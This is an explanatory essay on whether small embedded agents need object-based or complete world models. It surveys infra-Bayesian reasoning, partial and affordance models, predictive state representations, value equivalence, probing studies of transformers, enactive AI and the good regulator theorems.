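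*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes such a situation. Bob, a Bayesian, can bet on one of two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are each equally likely to be yes or no. An opponent called Omega, who is good at predicting both the answers and Bob's bets, chooses the question. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob thinks he has an even chance on either question, so he expects to gain 5 cents and bets. But if the two answers are independent, he is right about both only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega can choose a question that he will get wrong, so he loses three times in four and loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

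Ingrid, who reasons by Kosoy and Appel's method, considers every way Omega's choice of question might be related to the answers. For any bet, at least one of these gives her an expected loss. She loses nothing by refusing to bet, so she refuses. Bob could also avoid the loss by supposing that his bet influences the answer, but that would be an odd belief.

If Omega were choosing questions at random, Ingrid's caution would make her turn down 5 cents a round. The theory limits this loss by giving the agent many sets, each with a prior probability. Kosoy told AXRP that the agent can learn that the world lies in one of the narrower sets and take advantage of that.

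Planning for the worst case also complicates learning from experience. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In the first, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

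If the agent always says "tails", it can expect 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. If it always names the side that came up, it can expect 1 and 0.25. Always saying "tails" therefore has the better worst case. But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only the reward it can still win, each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it no longer has a reason to say "tails". It has a reason only if it also counts the reward it would have expected had the coin landed tails, which contributes 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Each distribution therefore needs an extra number to record this reward, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) calls an offset. An agent with a partial hypothesis thus has to keep track of expected reward from outcomes that didn't occur, even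 though it may not have to describe the odd bits.

### When the missing part matters

In the example, an agent that knows nothing about the odd bits can still score on the even bits, because neither set affects the other. The things in a kitchen do affect each other. Suppose a robot has an excellent hypothesis about kettles and none about gas. Its hypothesis allows some distributions in which the room explodes whatever the robot does. If the robot judges each plan by the worst of these distributions, it will rate boiling the kettle no better than flooding the floor.

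The robot needs a second hypothesis that puts an upper limit on the danger, such as a chance of explosion in the next hour below one in a million unless someone leaves the hob on. This hypothesis may be very crude, but it describes the part of the world that the robot was supposed to ignore. The reader's suggestion therefore holds only in a weaker form, in which a small agent can leave out most of the detail about most places but needs at least a rough limit on how much the places it ignores can affect it.

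The theory doesn't require either hypothesis to be about objects. The regularity in the even bits is a pattern of positions in a sequence, not a property of any object. Kosoy's example in the 2017 paper comes a little closer to describing objects. Each odd bit repeats the even bit before it, and the even bits can be anything. A robot would find the same pattern if it looked twice at each of a series of things that stayed in place between looks. It would learn that the things persist, but nothing else about them, including where one ends and the next begins.

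The theory also doesn't settle who picks the regularities. Kosoy's forecaster starts with a list of possible regularities and learns which ones are true, but it can't learn one that the list leaves out. If Kosoy put "tables stay where they are" on the list, she would in effect have built tables into the agent's world model. A very long list of simple patterns would avoid this, but checking them all would be a lot of work for a small agent.

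### Modelling only what the agent can do

Reinforcement learning offers a more practical way to choose which part of the world to model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) builds on the partial models that Talvitie and Singh described in 2009. A cook's model might be partial because it covers frying but not rewiring the cooker, or because it predicts when the oil will be hot but not how it will bubble.

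Khetarpal and colleagues use affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that a situation offers an agent, to choose which part of the world to model. In their version, each action comes with an intent, a description of what should happen when the agent takes it. A situation affords the action if the actual result is close enough to the intent. When a robot's hand is next to a block, "pick up the block" ends with the block in its gripper, so the situation affords that action. From across the room, the same movement would miss the block, so the situation doesn't afford it. The robot then needs to model only the actions that are likely to work.

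They prove two theorems about this. The first is a relative of the result by Richens, Abel and colleagues, with Richens among its authors, and concerns agents that can carry out tasks of up to n steps. Suppose that such an agent's chance of success is nearly always within ζ of the best possible. Then its choices contain enough information for someone to recover a model of the actions open to it, with a typical error in the probabilities of about

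½ × √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)))

When ζ is 0.1, this is about 0.11 for 25-step tasks and 0.055 for 100-step tasks. The proof assumes that the agent's choices are not random and that the agent can get from any state of the world to any other.

The theorem shows that a competent agent has a partial model, but the reader's suggestion depends on the converse, that an agent with only a partial model can be competent. The theorem also doesn't require the model to have parts, and neither does the lift controller's table.

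The second theorem is more useful. Suppose a robot has 40 possible actions and a task that only one sequence of six will accomplish. If it tries sequences at random, it will need 40^6 attempts on average, or about 4.1 billion. If a partial model narrows the choice to four actions, including every action the task requires, it will need only 4^6, or 4,096. But if the model leaves out even one required action, the robot will never succeed.

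To guard against this, Khetarpal and colleagues let the agent try the omitted actions occasionally. In the example, suppose exactly one step needs one of the other 36 actions. An agent that makes a sixth of its choices from those 36 needs about 550,000 attempts on average. It can't know in advance that a sixth is the right share, but if it adjusts the share by the method in the theorem, it needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts, where L is the number of steps. For six steps the factor is about 41, so the agent needs at most about 22 million attempts, still less than 1% of what it would need with no partial model.

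The protection works because the agent still has a list of all 40 actions and some way to find out what each one does. It has kept a rough version of the full model as a backup, much as the robot in the gas-filled kitchen needed a rough limit on the danger.

In a small set of experiments, Khetarpal and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together, and used a large language model to predict the result of each move. A planner with a full model considered every move. A planner with a partial model first used the language model to identify which moves were possible, then considered only those. With three blocks, the full-model planner found no rewarding state within its limit of four simulated searches, while the partial-model planner needed 2.75 searches on average and finished the task in five steps. A planner that got a correct list of possible moves from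 a program finished in two steps. With seven blocks, the average reward was 0.21 for the partial model and −0.84 for the full one. Each average comes from only four runs, and some differences between methods are smaller than the variation between runs.

In another test, the planner used the simulator itself as a perfect model of the blocks, but had an inaccurate list of possible moves. It failed badly when it had little time to search, because it had ruled out moves it needed and perfect predictions could not make up for that.

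The experiments have an obvious weakness as evidence that a small agent can manage with a model of part of the world. The partial model is extracted from a language model trained on internet-scale text, and its advantage is that the planner consults less of that language model. Even this reduction didn't appear in the three-block test, where the partial version called the language model about 43 times and the full version about 40.

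The researchers also chose which parts of the world the model covered. They wrote the robot's intents in English, including the rule that a block is movable only if nothing is on top of it, and the actions were already phrased like "pick up the orange block". So the robot's partial model was about objects because the researchers had described the task in terms of objects. An agent might instead use its rewards to determine what to model, keeping only the differences that affect how good its actions are. This approach is known as value equivalence.

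### Keeping up with a big world

The right part to model may also change. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" (2024) is that the world is much bigger than any agent in it. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) builds on this hypothesis and concludes that an agent may be too small to learn the best fixed solution and should keep adapting an approximate one. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes such an agent's task as taking in the right information, keeping it and later discarding it.

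*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a sequence of coin flips that shows how much an agent can gain from this, although the post uses it for another purpose. The sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. An agent that assumes the coin has a fixed bias will estimate that bias from all the flips so far. At the end of each long run, it will give a probability close to two thirds to the side that has just come up, right before an even longer run of the other side. If it always guesses the side it thinks more likely, it will be wrong about a third of the time forever.

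A second agent remembers only the most recent flip and guesses that the next will be the same. It makes one mistake at the start of each new run, for a total of nine in the first 1,023 flips after the opening one, compared with about 340 for the first agent. It has less memory and no model of the coin in general, but it does far better because it models the current run.

Lewandowski and colleagues try to state the hypothesis precisely for embedded agents. They imagine a world like the infinite grid of Conway's Game of Life, in which the agent is a finite patch of squares. The patch has finite memory, so however large it is, there are patterns of behaviour it can't produce. This is a cleaner version of the argument from size in *Embedded Agency*, because the agent's limits follow from its being part of the grid.

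They then give the agent a goal, which they call interactivity. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, an agent's interactivity is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

It is high when the agent's future behavior is complex but largely predictable from its past behavior. They prove that an agent pursuing a practical version of this goal is limited by its capacity, and that if it ever stops learning, it does worse than it could have.

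The second half of that result is less surprising than it sounds. In the practical version, interactivity is the amount by which continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition, as Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge. The proof does not extend to an agent whose goal is to keep the chairs dry, which might learn all it needs in a week. The experiments also involved no world to model, since the agent observed only its own actions. They showed that one kind of neural network could keep its interactivity up while a more commonly used kind could not.

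Still, the coin-flip agent shows that tracking can help when the agent has a way to detect change, as it did when the most recent flip revealed that the run had changed. A robot that has set aside its model of the kitchen to concentrate on the hall will get no such signal from the hall if a pan catches fire. It needs a smoke alarm, or some equally crude way of watching the places it isn't modelling. When it goes back to the kitchen, it will also have to relearn everything it didn't keep. A short note that the table is by the window would save it a lot of work, which is a reason to remember objects even if it never uses that memory while it is away.

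### Three models of one town

The commenter under *Embedded World-Models* who mentioned families, organisations and ideologies described another way to use partial models. An agent could keep a separate model of each, even though all three concern the same people. In a town of 10,000 people, the family model would help predict who will inherit a house, the organisation model who will be at work on Monday, and the ideology model how the town will vote. The commenter accepted that an agent could merge the models, but thought it might be wasteful to model everything for a problem that depends on only one of them, and suspected that people switch between models in a similar way.

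Kosoy's theorem shows that if each model is a set of distributions and the truth lies in all three sets, her forecaster's predictions will eventually fit all three without anyone having to merge them. The sets would have to allow for exceptions to generalisations about families, but they can, because "at least 95% likely" defines a set just as "certain" does.

Partial models are harder to use for questions that involve two of them at once. Suppose that a factory employing 300 people closes, and the agent wants to know how many households will lose a wage. If its organisation model contains only the number of jobs and its family model only the number of households, the answer could be anywhere from 150, if every employee is married to a colleague, to 300, if no two employees live together. The agent should then forecast the whole range. That is good enough for some purposes, but a council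 deciding how many families to help would want a more precise number.

Joining models can also go wrong when each seems sound by itself. Another commenter under the post cited a warning from Paul Davis's work on military simulations that component models are usually built for particular purposes and rely on unwritten assumptions. For instance, the family model might list a student as living at home, while the organisation model lists her as working in another city.

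The agent could narrow the range if it knew which worker in one model was which parent in the other. To match them, it needs something that appears in both models and stays the same between them, and the obvious candidate is the individual person. This is a better argument for objects than any based on a single partial model, because here objects link the models, which the separate models can't do alone. It doesn't quite show that the agent needs people in its ontology, since matching the records by tax number would give the same answer. However, the tax office had to identify individual people before it could number them.

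## World models with no objects in them

A single model of the whole town wouldn't need people to link its parts, and it might predict the vote or the effects of the factory closing without representing anyone. The lift controller's table has no objects in it either, but such tables are impractical for larger problems. Reinforcement learning researchers have developed two kinds of model that are more serious candidates, and neither kind's definition mentions objects. In a predictive state representation, the agent represents everything it knows about the present as probabilities of what it would observe if it took certain actions. A value-equivalent model only has to evaluate the agent's plans correctly.

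### A cup described by touch

Models of a world that the agent can't fully see usually include hidden states. The agent assumes the world is in one of several states and keeps a probability for each. In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed replacing hidden states with tests. A test is a sequence of actions, each paired with an observation, and it succeeds if the agent takes those actions and gets those observations.

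*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) derives the idea from an infinite table. Each row is a history of everything the agent has done and observed so far, and each column is a test. Each entry is the probability that the test will succeed after that history. In many worlds, every column is a weighted sum of the same few columns. The tests in those columns are the core tests, and their current probabilities make up the agent's entire state.

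As a small example, suppose a robot works in the dark beside a table that may have a cup on it. When the robot reaches out, it feels something with a probability of 0.8 if the cup is there and 0.2 if it isn't. After each reach, there is a 10% chance that someone takes the cup away or, if it was missing, puts it back. The robot needs only two core tests, "reach and feel something" and "reach and feel nothing". If their probabilities are q and 1 − q, the probability of feeling something on both of the next two reaches is

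0.772q − 0.128(1 − q)

and the probability of feeling nothing and then something is

0.128q + 0.228(1 − q)

Suppose q starts at 0.5. The probability of two touches in a row is then 0.322. If the robot reaches out and feels something, it divides 0.322 by 0.5, the probability of that first touch, and q becomes 0.644. Another touch raises q to about 0.70. If the robot had felt nothing on the first reach, the other formula would have given 0.178, and q would have fallen to 0.356.

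These rules don't mention a cup, and the robot could estimate all four weights from a record of what it felt. One of the weights is negative, so it can't be a probability. Hidden-state models don't allow negative weights, and Singh and colleagues identify this as the main reason predictive state representations can describe more worlds. A world with k hidden states never needs more than k core tests, but some worlds that need only a few core tests would need infinitely many hidden states. The representation also loses nothing that the agent could observe. The central idea, according to *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), is that an agent that knew the expected outcomes of all possible tests would know everything about the state of the system.

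The robot can also cope with some changes to its task. Suppose someone fits it with a lamp and a camera that detects a cup 95% of the time when one is there and 5% of the time when one isn't. The probability of detecting a cup is 1.5q − 0.25, so the robot can keep its old state and learn two new numbers. A robot with an explicit cup in its model would also have to learn two. But if the new task is to keep the cup on the table, someone has to express that goal as a test. Rewarding the robot for feeling something wouldn't be enough, because it could earn the same reward with a brick.

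Having many objects is a bigger problem. Ten independent cups have 2^10 joint states, so the list could need 1,024 core tests. Singh and colleagues describe a similar case, a ring of k bits with only one visible. The agent can rotate the ring either way or flip the visible bit. A representation that uses only weighted sums of probabilities needs 2^k core tests, but one that can combine probabilities in more complicated ways needs only k + 1. For ten bits, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. A natural choice would include tests like "rotate three places and see a 1", each of which concerns a single bit. The reduction would then come from treating the bits separately, as in the factoring argument for objects.

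A model can also be made shorter without dividing the system into separate things. In another of their examples, from Littman, Sutton and Singh, a system drifts at random along a row of five positions. A reset sends it to the right-hand end and shows a 1 if it was already there. If the system drifts zero, one, two, three or four times after a reset, the probability of seeing a 1 on the next reset is 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 or 0.375 respectively. With further drifting, each value after the first still appears twice before the next, lower one. Two neighbouring probabilities are therefore enough to locate the agent in the series, and they can replace the list of five.

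### A false model that gives the right values

A predictive state representation has to predict every observation correctly, even those that don't affect the agent's choices. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that an agent with limited capacity should devote it to what its planning will use.

Planning here means estimating how much reward to expect from each state. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a function v gives each state a number, such as an estimate of future reward. The agent improves its estimate with a step called a Bellman update:

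T_π v(s) = the expected value of r + γ v(s′)

Here s is the current state, r is the reward for the action that π chooses, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Repeating the step eventually gives the true value of following π. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

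A model can satisfy this definition and still be wrong about the world. Suppose a robot earns one point a minute for sweeping a room. A chair stands on the left or the right of the room, and each minute there is a 30% chance that someone moves it to the other side. In the robot's model, the chair never moves. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, sweeping forever is worth 10 points wherever the chair is. The true model gives 1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10) = 10, and the false one gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the two are value-equivalent for this policy and this value function. The same is true of a model with any other probability that the chair moves.

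That leaves a small agent a lot of freedom. Grimm and colleagues calculate how much for a world with |S| states and |A| actions where the agent already knows the rewards. For m policies and k functions, all suitably independent of one another, the value-equivalent models form a space of at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions. With 1,000 states, four actions, four policies and 50 functions, the limit is 3.8 million dimensions, only slightly fewer than the about 4 million for all possible models.

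The usual way to fit a model is to make the observed changes of state as probable as possible. Grimm and colleagues prove that this can miss a value-equivalent model even when the agent could represent one. They also compared the two methods on small problems, including navigating four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart, while limiting the size of the models. Value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and their advantage was greatest when the limits were tight. These results directly support leaving things out of a small agent's model, although even the largest of these problems is far smaller than working in a kitchen.

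MuZero, a DeepMind program, is the best-known large example. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a model that it had also learned. Grimm and colleagues suggest that this model only has to be right about values and choices of move, though they acknowledge that their account leaves out many important details. A model could meet that requirement without representing a bishop, but MuZero's network may represent one anyway.

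The robot's model causes problems when the task changes. Suppose the robot now earns a point for each minute the chair spends on the left, and nothing for sweeping. Under the true model, the future is worth about 5.8 points if the chair is on the left and 4.2 if it is on the right. The robot's model gives 10 and 0. If someone offers to move the chair from right to left for 3 points, the robot will accept, expecting to gain 10 points before the fee. It will actually gain about 1.6, which is less than the fee. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) counts such models' ability to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task as an advantage, but the robot's old task didn't require it to learn what it needs for the new one.

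A wider range of tasks would have prevented the mistake. For example, including a function that equals 1 when the chair is on the left and 0 when it is on the right would have ruled out the false model. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of value-equivalent models until only the true one remains. An agent that has to prepare for every task therefore needs an accurate model, but that model could still be a table like the lift controller's, with no part that represents the chair.

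### Reading out the cup

Someone who thinks objects are unavoidable can reply that the robot in the dark does represent the cup. Its q equals 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability that the cup is there, so anyone who knows how the hand works can calculate that probability as (q − 0.2)/0.6. When q is 0.644, the probability is 0.74. On this view, the numbers represent objects, and "no objects" describes only the model's format.

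The reply is convincing for one cup but less clearly so for two. Suppose the robot always reaches for two independent cups at once, one with each hand, and stores the probabilities of the four possible results: touching both, only the left, only the right, or neither. Adding the first two numbers gives the probability of touching something on the left, so the left cup is easy to read out. Now suppose we want to raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing the probability of a touch on the right. If the probability on the right is 0.5, the four numbers change from 0.25 each to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. If the probability on the right is 0.9, they change from 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05 to 0.72, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.02. The changes differ, so whoever makes them has to take the right cup into account. A robot that stored one number for each hand would need to change only one of them.

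This suggests a test for an implicit object. An observer should be able to find one internal variable to read and change, and changing it should alter all the agent's predictions about that object and no others. The variable could be a single stored number or a fixed combination of many. The robot with one number for each hand passes. The robot with four joint probabilities passes the reading part but fails the test because it has no single variable to change.

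The condition that no other predictions change needs some care, because objects affect each other. If a robot that is about to pour tea becomes surer that the cup is there, it should also become surer that the table will stay dry. The prediction about the table is partly about the cup, so a change in it doesn't violate the condition, but a change in the robot's prediction of tomorrow's weather would.

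*deconfusing ontology in ai alignment*, a post on LessWrong, questions whether researchers should expect to find anything of this kind. It challenges a two-stage picture of the mind, which it calls "biphasic cognition", and suggests that many researchers assume this picture without defining it. In this picture, a system F first uses a function O to translate its input x into an ontology, and a reasoner R then works on the result, so that F(x) = R(O(x)). The loose version requires only that F could be rewritten in this way, while the strict version requires a point in the system's own computation where translation stops and reasoning starts.

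The post argues that this picture comes from how human thought seems from the inside, and that there is little evidence that it applies to other minds. In an image-recognition network, for example, early layers combine small features into larger ones. Later layers may go on filtering in the same way, rather than starting to reason once the high-level features are complete. There might then be no ontology to find, only abstractions scattered through the network. There might also be many places to divide the computation, each giving a different ontology. If a method could divide it anywhere, finding an ontology would tell researchers very little. The post compares this research to chemists refining the properties of phlogiston, a substance whose existence they had taken for granted, but admits that it may be attacking a straw man.

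One of the three commenters liked the picture as a toy model but didn't usually think of ontology that way. They suggested thinking of it instead as the variables and functions in a program that predicts the world, or as the latent variables in a Bayesian learner's model, and said that ontology is mostly about how an agent factors its thinking. This answers part of the objection, because a factor doesn't have to sit at a boundary between two stages. The variable for a cup could run through several layers and still pass the test. But the commenter didn't show that a network will factor its model into anything like cups.

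Another commenter pointed out that researchers are often talking about future AIs, which many expect to be more like agents with world models, though this is heavily debated. In the remaining reply, an ontology is any way of telling one thing from another, so even a light sensor with an on-off output has one. That definition resolves the post's doubt but also removes most of the claim about objects, because the sensor distinguishes bright from dark without representing anything that persists or has properties of its own.

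### Planets without gravity

Experiments on trained networks can show whether a network that predicts well has also learned the expected structure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of new orbits had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, in which the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next.

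They gave the network a little information about a new task and tested how it generalised. When they trained it further on 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in many other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out the distance between the planet and its sun. With a simpler method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

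The result counts against the assumption that a model that predicts accurately must have learned the true laws. It doesn't show that a network can predict without objects, because Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer the coordinates of each planet separately. The input was already divided into planets, and the transformer seemed to be missing the law that governs them.

Two replies from 2026 dispute the explanation. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) attribute the result to the extra training, which they argue can destroy the structure it is supposed to reveal. They leave the network unchanged and fit a linear probe, which estimates a physical quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. On systems outside the training range, they report a correlation above 0.90 with the inverse-square pattern of gravity, compared with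 about 0.05 for methods that adapt the network. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the extra training made the network discard changing quantities such as speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. That would be consistent with the formulas that left out distance. They also found that adapting a network could make it look successful when it had failed to learn a simulated supernova.

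Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network failed to learn Newton's mechanics and look for the cause in its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the positions from these codes only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. Their networks learned to predict a simpler set of orbits well, but what they learned depended on how much of the past they were given.

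A network given only the two most recent positions represented the forces with an R² of about 0.999. One given 100 positions represented the size and shape of the whole ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The second network also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. So two networks trained on the same orbits can rely on different quantities, and the one with less memory came closer to Newton's laws. This gives some support to the idea that limits force an agent to find compact laws, although an agent that only had to predict the next position would have done better with the longer memory.

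The same results show why being able to read a variable from a network isn't enough to show that the network uses it. Forces were still readable at an R² of about 0.9 in the network that seemed to be fitting ellipses, and the ellipse was about as readable in the network that seemed to be calculating forces. Vafa and colleagues had already warned that when several descriptions of the world are readable from a network, an ordinary probe can't show which one it uses. Both replies rely on such readouts. The full test would require changing the variable for one planet and checking that only the predictions that depend on that planet change.

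Researchers have come closer to doing this with the board game Othello. Several groups trained networks on lists of moves without showing them the board. According to *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026), researchers argued in 2023 that linear probes for the board state are causally connected to how such a network functions, while a 2024 analysis found that its world model was fragmented. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) lists similar probing work on the game-playing program AlphaZero and on recurrent world models. However, a probe alone tests only the reading part.

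Vafa and colleagues found that their own Othello networks often reconstructed the board wrongly but still got the set of legal moves right. When learning new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.62 out of 1 for telling different boards apart when learning new tasks, while an untrained one scored 0.84. Like the robot with the motionless chair, these networks had kept the information their original task required. Some new tasks, such as working out which colour has more discs, require more information about the board. Networks that were better at treating identical boards alike and telling different boards apart also did better on those tasks.

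## Whether a capable agent needs a world model at all

The networks trained on planets and Othello moves had to predict what came next, which requires a model of some kind. Some robots seem to manage without one. A robot that turns left whenever something touches its front bumper may well find its way out of a cluttered room without predicting what any turn will do. If such robots could become generally capable, the claim that capable agents need a world model would be false, and both claims about objects, which depend on it, would be false too.

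### The world as its own model

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended the possibility that a capable agent needs no world model. His slogan was that the world is its own best model. As Richens and colleagues describe his view, all intelligent behaviour can come from agents that keep sensing and acting, without needing to learn explicit representations of the world. A robot that needs to know where the table is can look. What it sees will be up to date, and it doesn't have to store anything, which matters a good deal for a small agent.

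Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, cite Brooks's robots as evidence that coherent behaviour can emerge without a central representation. The robots spread perception and action over many interacting routines instead of arranging them in successive stages. Their earlier example is Pengi, a program that Philip Agre and David Chapman described in 1987. Pengi had no explicit world model, and its perceptions triggered its actions directly.

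A program might play a game without keeping a list of the objects in it. In a game where bees chase the player, a conventional program would give each bee a number and record its position. Another program could have a single slot for "the bee chasing me", which it fills afresh at every moment by looking, and a rule for running away from whatever is in the slot. If bee 7 gives up and bee 12 takes over, the second program carries on as before. It doesn't record whether this is the same bee as a minute ago, so it has no objects in the sense of things that persist through time. But it still has to pick out a bee from the background whenever it looks.

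Rafiee and Sutton call their position enactive, a term from cognitive science for the view that perceiving is something an agent does. On this view, perceiving means knowing how one's movements change what one senses. Someone who moves their eyes to the left expects the scene to shift to the right, and someone who runs a hand over cloth learns its texture from the vibrations. Rafiee and Sutton argue that no internal model, however elaborate, can capture everything about an open-ended world, so an agent needs continual contact with it. They find support in the big world hypothesis, which Sutton helped formulate.

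Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the agent needs high-level models because the world is too big for it, while Rafiee and Sutton conclude from the same fact that the agent should keep observing the world. An agent can do both, just as a driver can use a road map and still watch the traffic.

Their example of what goes wrong without action comes from a 2024 article by Goddu, Noë and Thompson. A system that has only watched traffic lights may predict the order of the colours perfectly. If the light breaks down, the system has nothing else to try, whereas an agent that has learned by acting could press the crossing button or look for the fault. This is a fair criticism of systems that only watch, but an agent that presses the button for a reason must expect this to change the light, and whatever gives it that expectation is a world model as defined here.

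Rafiee and Sutton come close to accepting this. They list predictive state representations and learned world models among the methods that capture part of what they want, because these let an agent anticipate how its actions will change its observations. They reject the idea that an agent first builds a stand-in for the world and then consults it instead of the world. So they object mostly to one form of model and one way of using it. They propose no agent or experiment, and they leave open how to measure skilful engagement with the world.

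A long-standing objection to Brooks's slogan is that some tasks concern things that are absent or merely possible. A robot can't look at next week's weather or at a cup in a locked cupboard. It also can't see whether a shelf would hold another ten books, and loading the books to find out may break the shelf.

The objection shows that the robot needs something besides its present senses, but that could be very little. A rule against putting more than 20 books on a shelf would protect the shelf without the robot having to predict anything, because whoever wrote the rule had already made the prediction. This works as long as somebody has foreseen the task. An agent that faces new tasks can't rely on that, and the more serious theorems about world models concern agents of this kind.

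### Good regulators

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* thought that a theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) had settled the question. The commenter took the theorem to mean that an agent will choose worse actions than it could have unless its model is isomorphic to the world, meaning identical in structure. This was meant to explain why it matters that the agent is smaller than the world.

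The theorem proves much less than the paper's title suggests. It concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds to the extent that it makes the outcome predictable, which in technical terms means minimising the outcome's entropy. Conant and Ashby show that a regulator that is as successful as possible and no more complicated than necessary always gives the same response to the same state. They count this fixed pattern of responses as a model of the system.

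Suppose a heating controller keeps a room comfortable by setting the heat to high in freezing weather, low in cold weather, and off in mild or warm weather. The controller is a model by this standard, although it treats mild and warm days alike and predicts nothing about tomorrow. In a room that stays comfortable without heating, a controller that is always off would be a model too. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem allows constant responses like this, and they don't regard a fixed pattern of responses as meaningful evidence of a model.

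The theorem doesn't cover every good regulator. If two settings had the same effect on mild days, a controller that tossed a coin between them would work just as well, but the theorem wouldn't cover it because it would be more complicated than necessary. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, as others had before them.

The commenter's conclusion about size doesn't follow either. The heating controller has three responses to four kinds of weather, but three could be enough for a million kinds if many of them needed the same response. The controller would then perfectly regulate something far more complicated than itself.

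In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth writes that the title and summary of the 1970 paper may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. One of his improved versions, the "Little Less Silly" theorem, covers regulators with imperfect knowledge of the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to cases where chance also affects the outcome.

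A regulator comes closer to having a model in the ordinary sense when its knowledge is imperfect. A heating controller that can't measure the weather might rely on frost on the window or the sound of the wind. Its best response depends only on how probable each kind of weather is given what it has observed, so it can respond in the same way to any two observations that lead to the same probabilities. But it can still ignore any difference in the weather that doesn't affect the heating.

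Conant and Ashby's regulator has only one task. The controller has a stronger reason to keep a model if it must store what it has learned before it finds out which of several tasks it will face. Without one, it may have discarded information that its next task requires, like the robot with the motionless chair.

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that the original theorem and a related principle from control theory both define "internal model" so loosely that the term applies to systems that don't use one. If so, neither result is evidence that agents need internal models.

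Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but they change what it means to have a model. They start with an agent, its environment and a set of acceptable situations. The agent is a good regulator if there is some group of acceptable situations that it never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret each of the agent's internal states as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the group.

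For example, suppose a thermostat must keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. After each change, the thermostat turns the heater on if the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. If the room is at 19 with the heater on, the room will reach 20 and the heater will go off. A minute later, the room will be at 19 again with the heater on.

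These two situations form a group that the thermostat never leaves. An observer who chooses this group will say the thermostat believes the room is exactly 19 degrees when the heater is on and exactly 20 when it is off. Another observer could choose a larger group, in which the room is between 18 and 21 degrees when the heater is on and between 19 and 22 when it is off. The thermostat never leaves this group either, so the second observer will attribute vaguer beliefs to it. In both cases the beliefs change as they should, given what the thermostat does and senses.

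The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is met. Virgo and colleagues accept that these beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that the theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes, and they see little reason to take that belief seriously. The other extreme is a detective whose beliefs change as he gradually rules out suspects.

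This result is more careful than the 1970 one, but it doesn't support the claim that a capable agent needs a world model, because a doorstop contains nothing that can make predictions.

### Questioning an agent about its world

Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by trying to recover facts about the environment from what the agent does. A doorstop makes no choices from which anyone could learn about the door.

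They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent has at least two actions, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. They also assume that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes, that the agent sees the state of the environment at every step, and that its choices are not random.

The agent also accepts goals. A simple goal is to reach one of a given set of states, or to take a given action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals it contains. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

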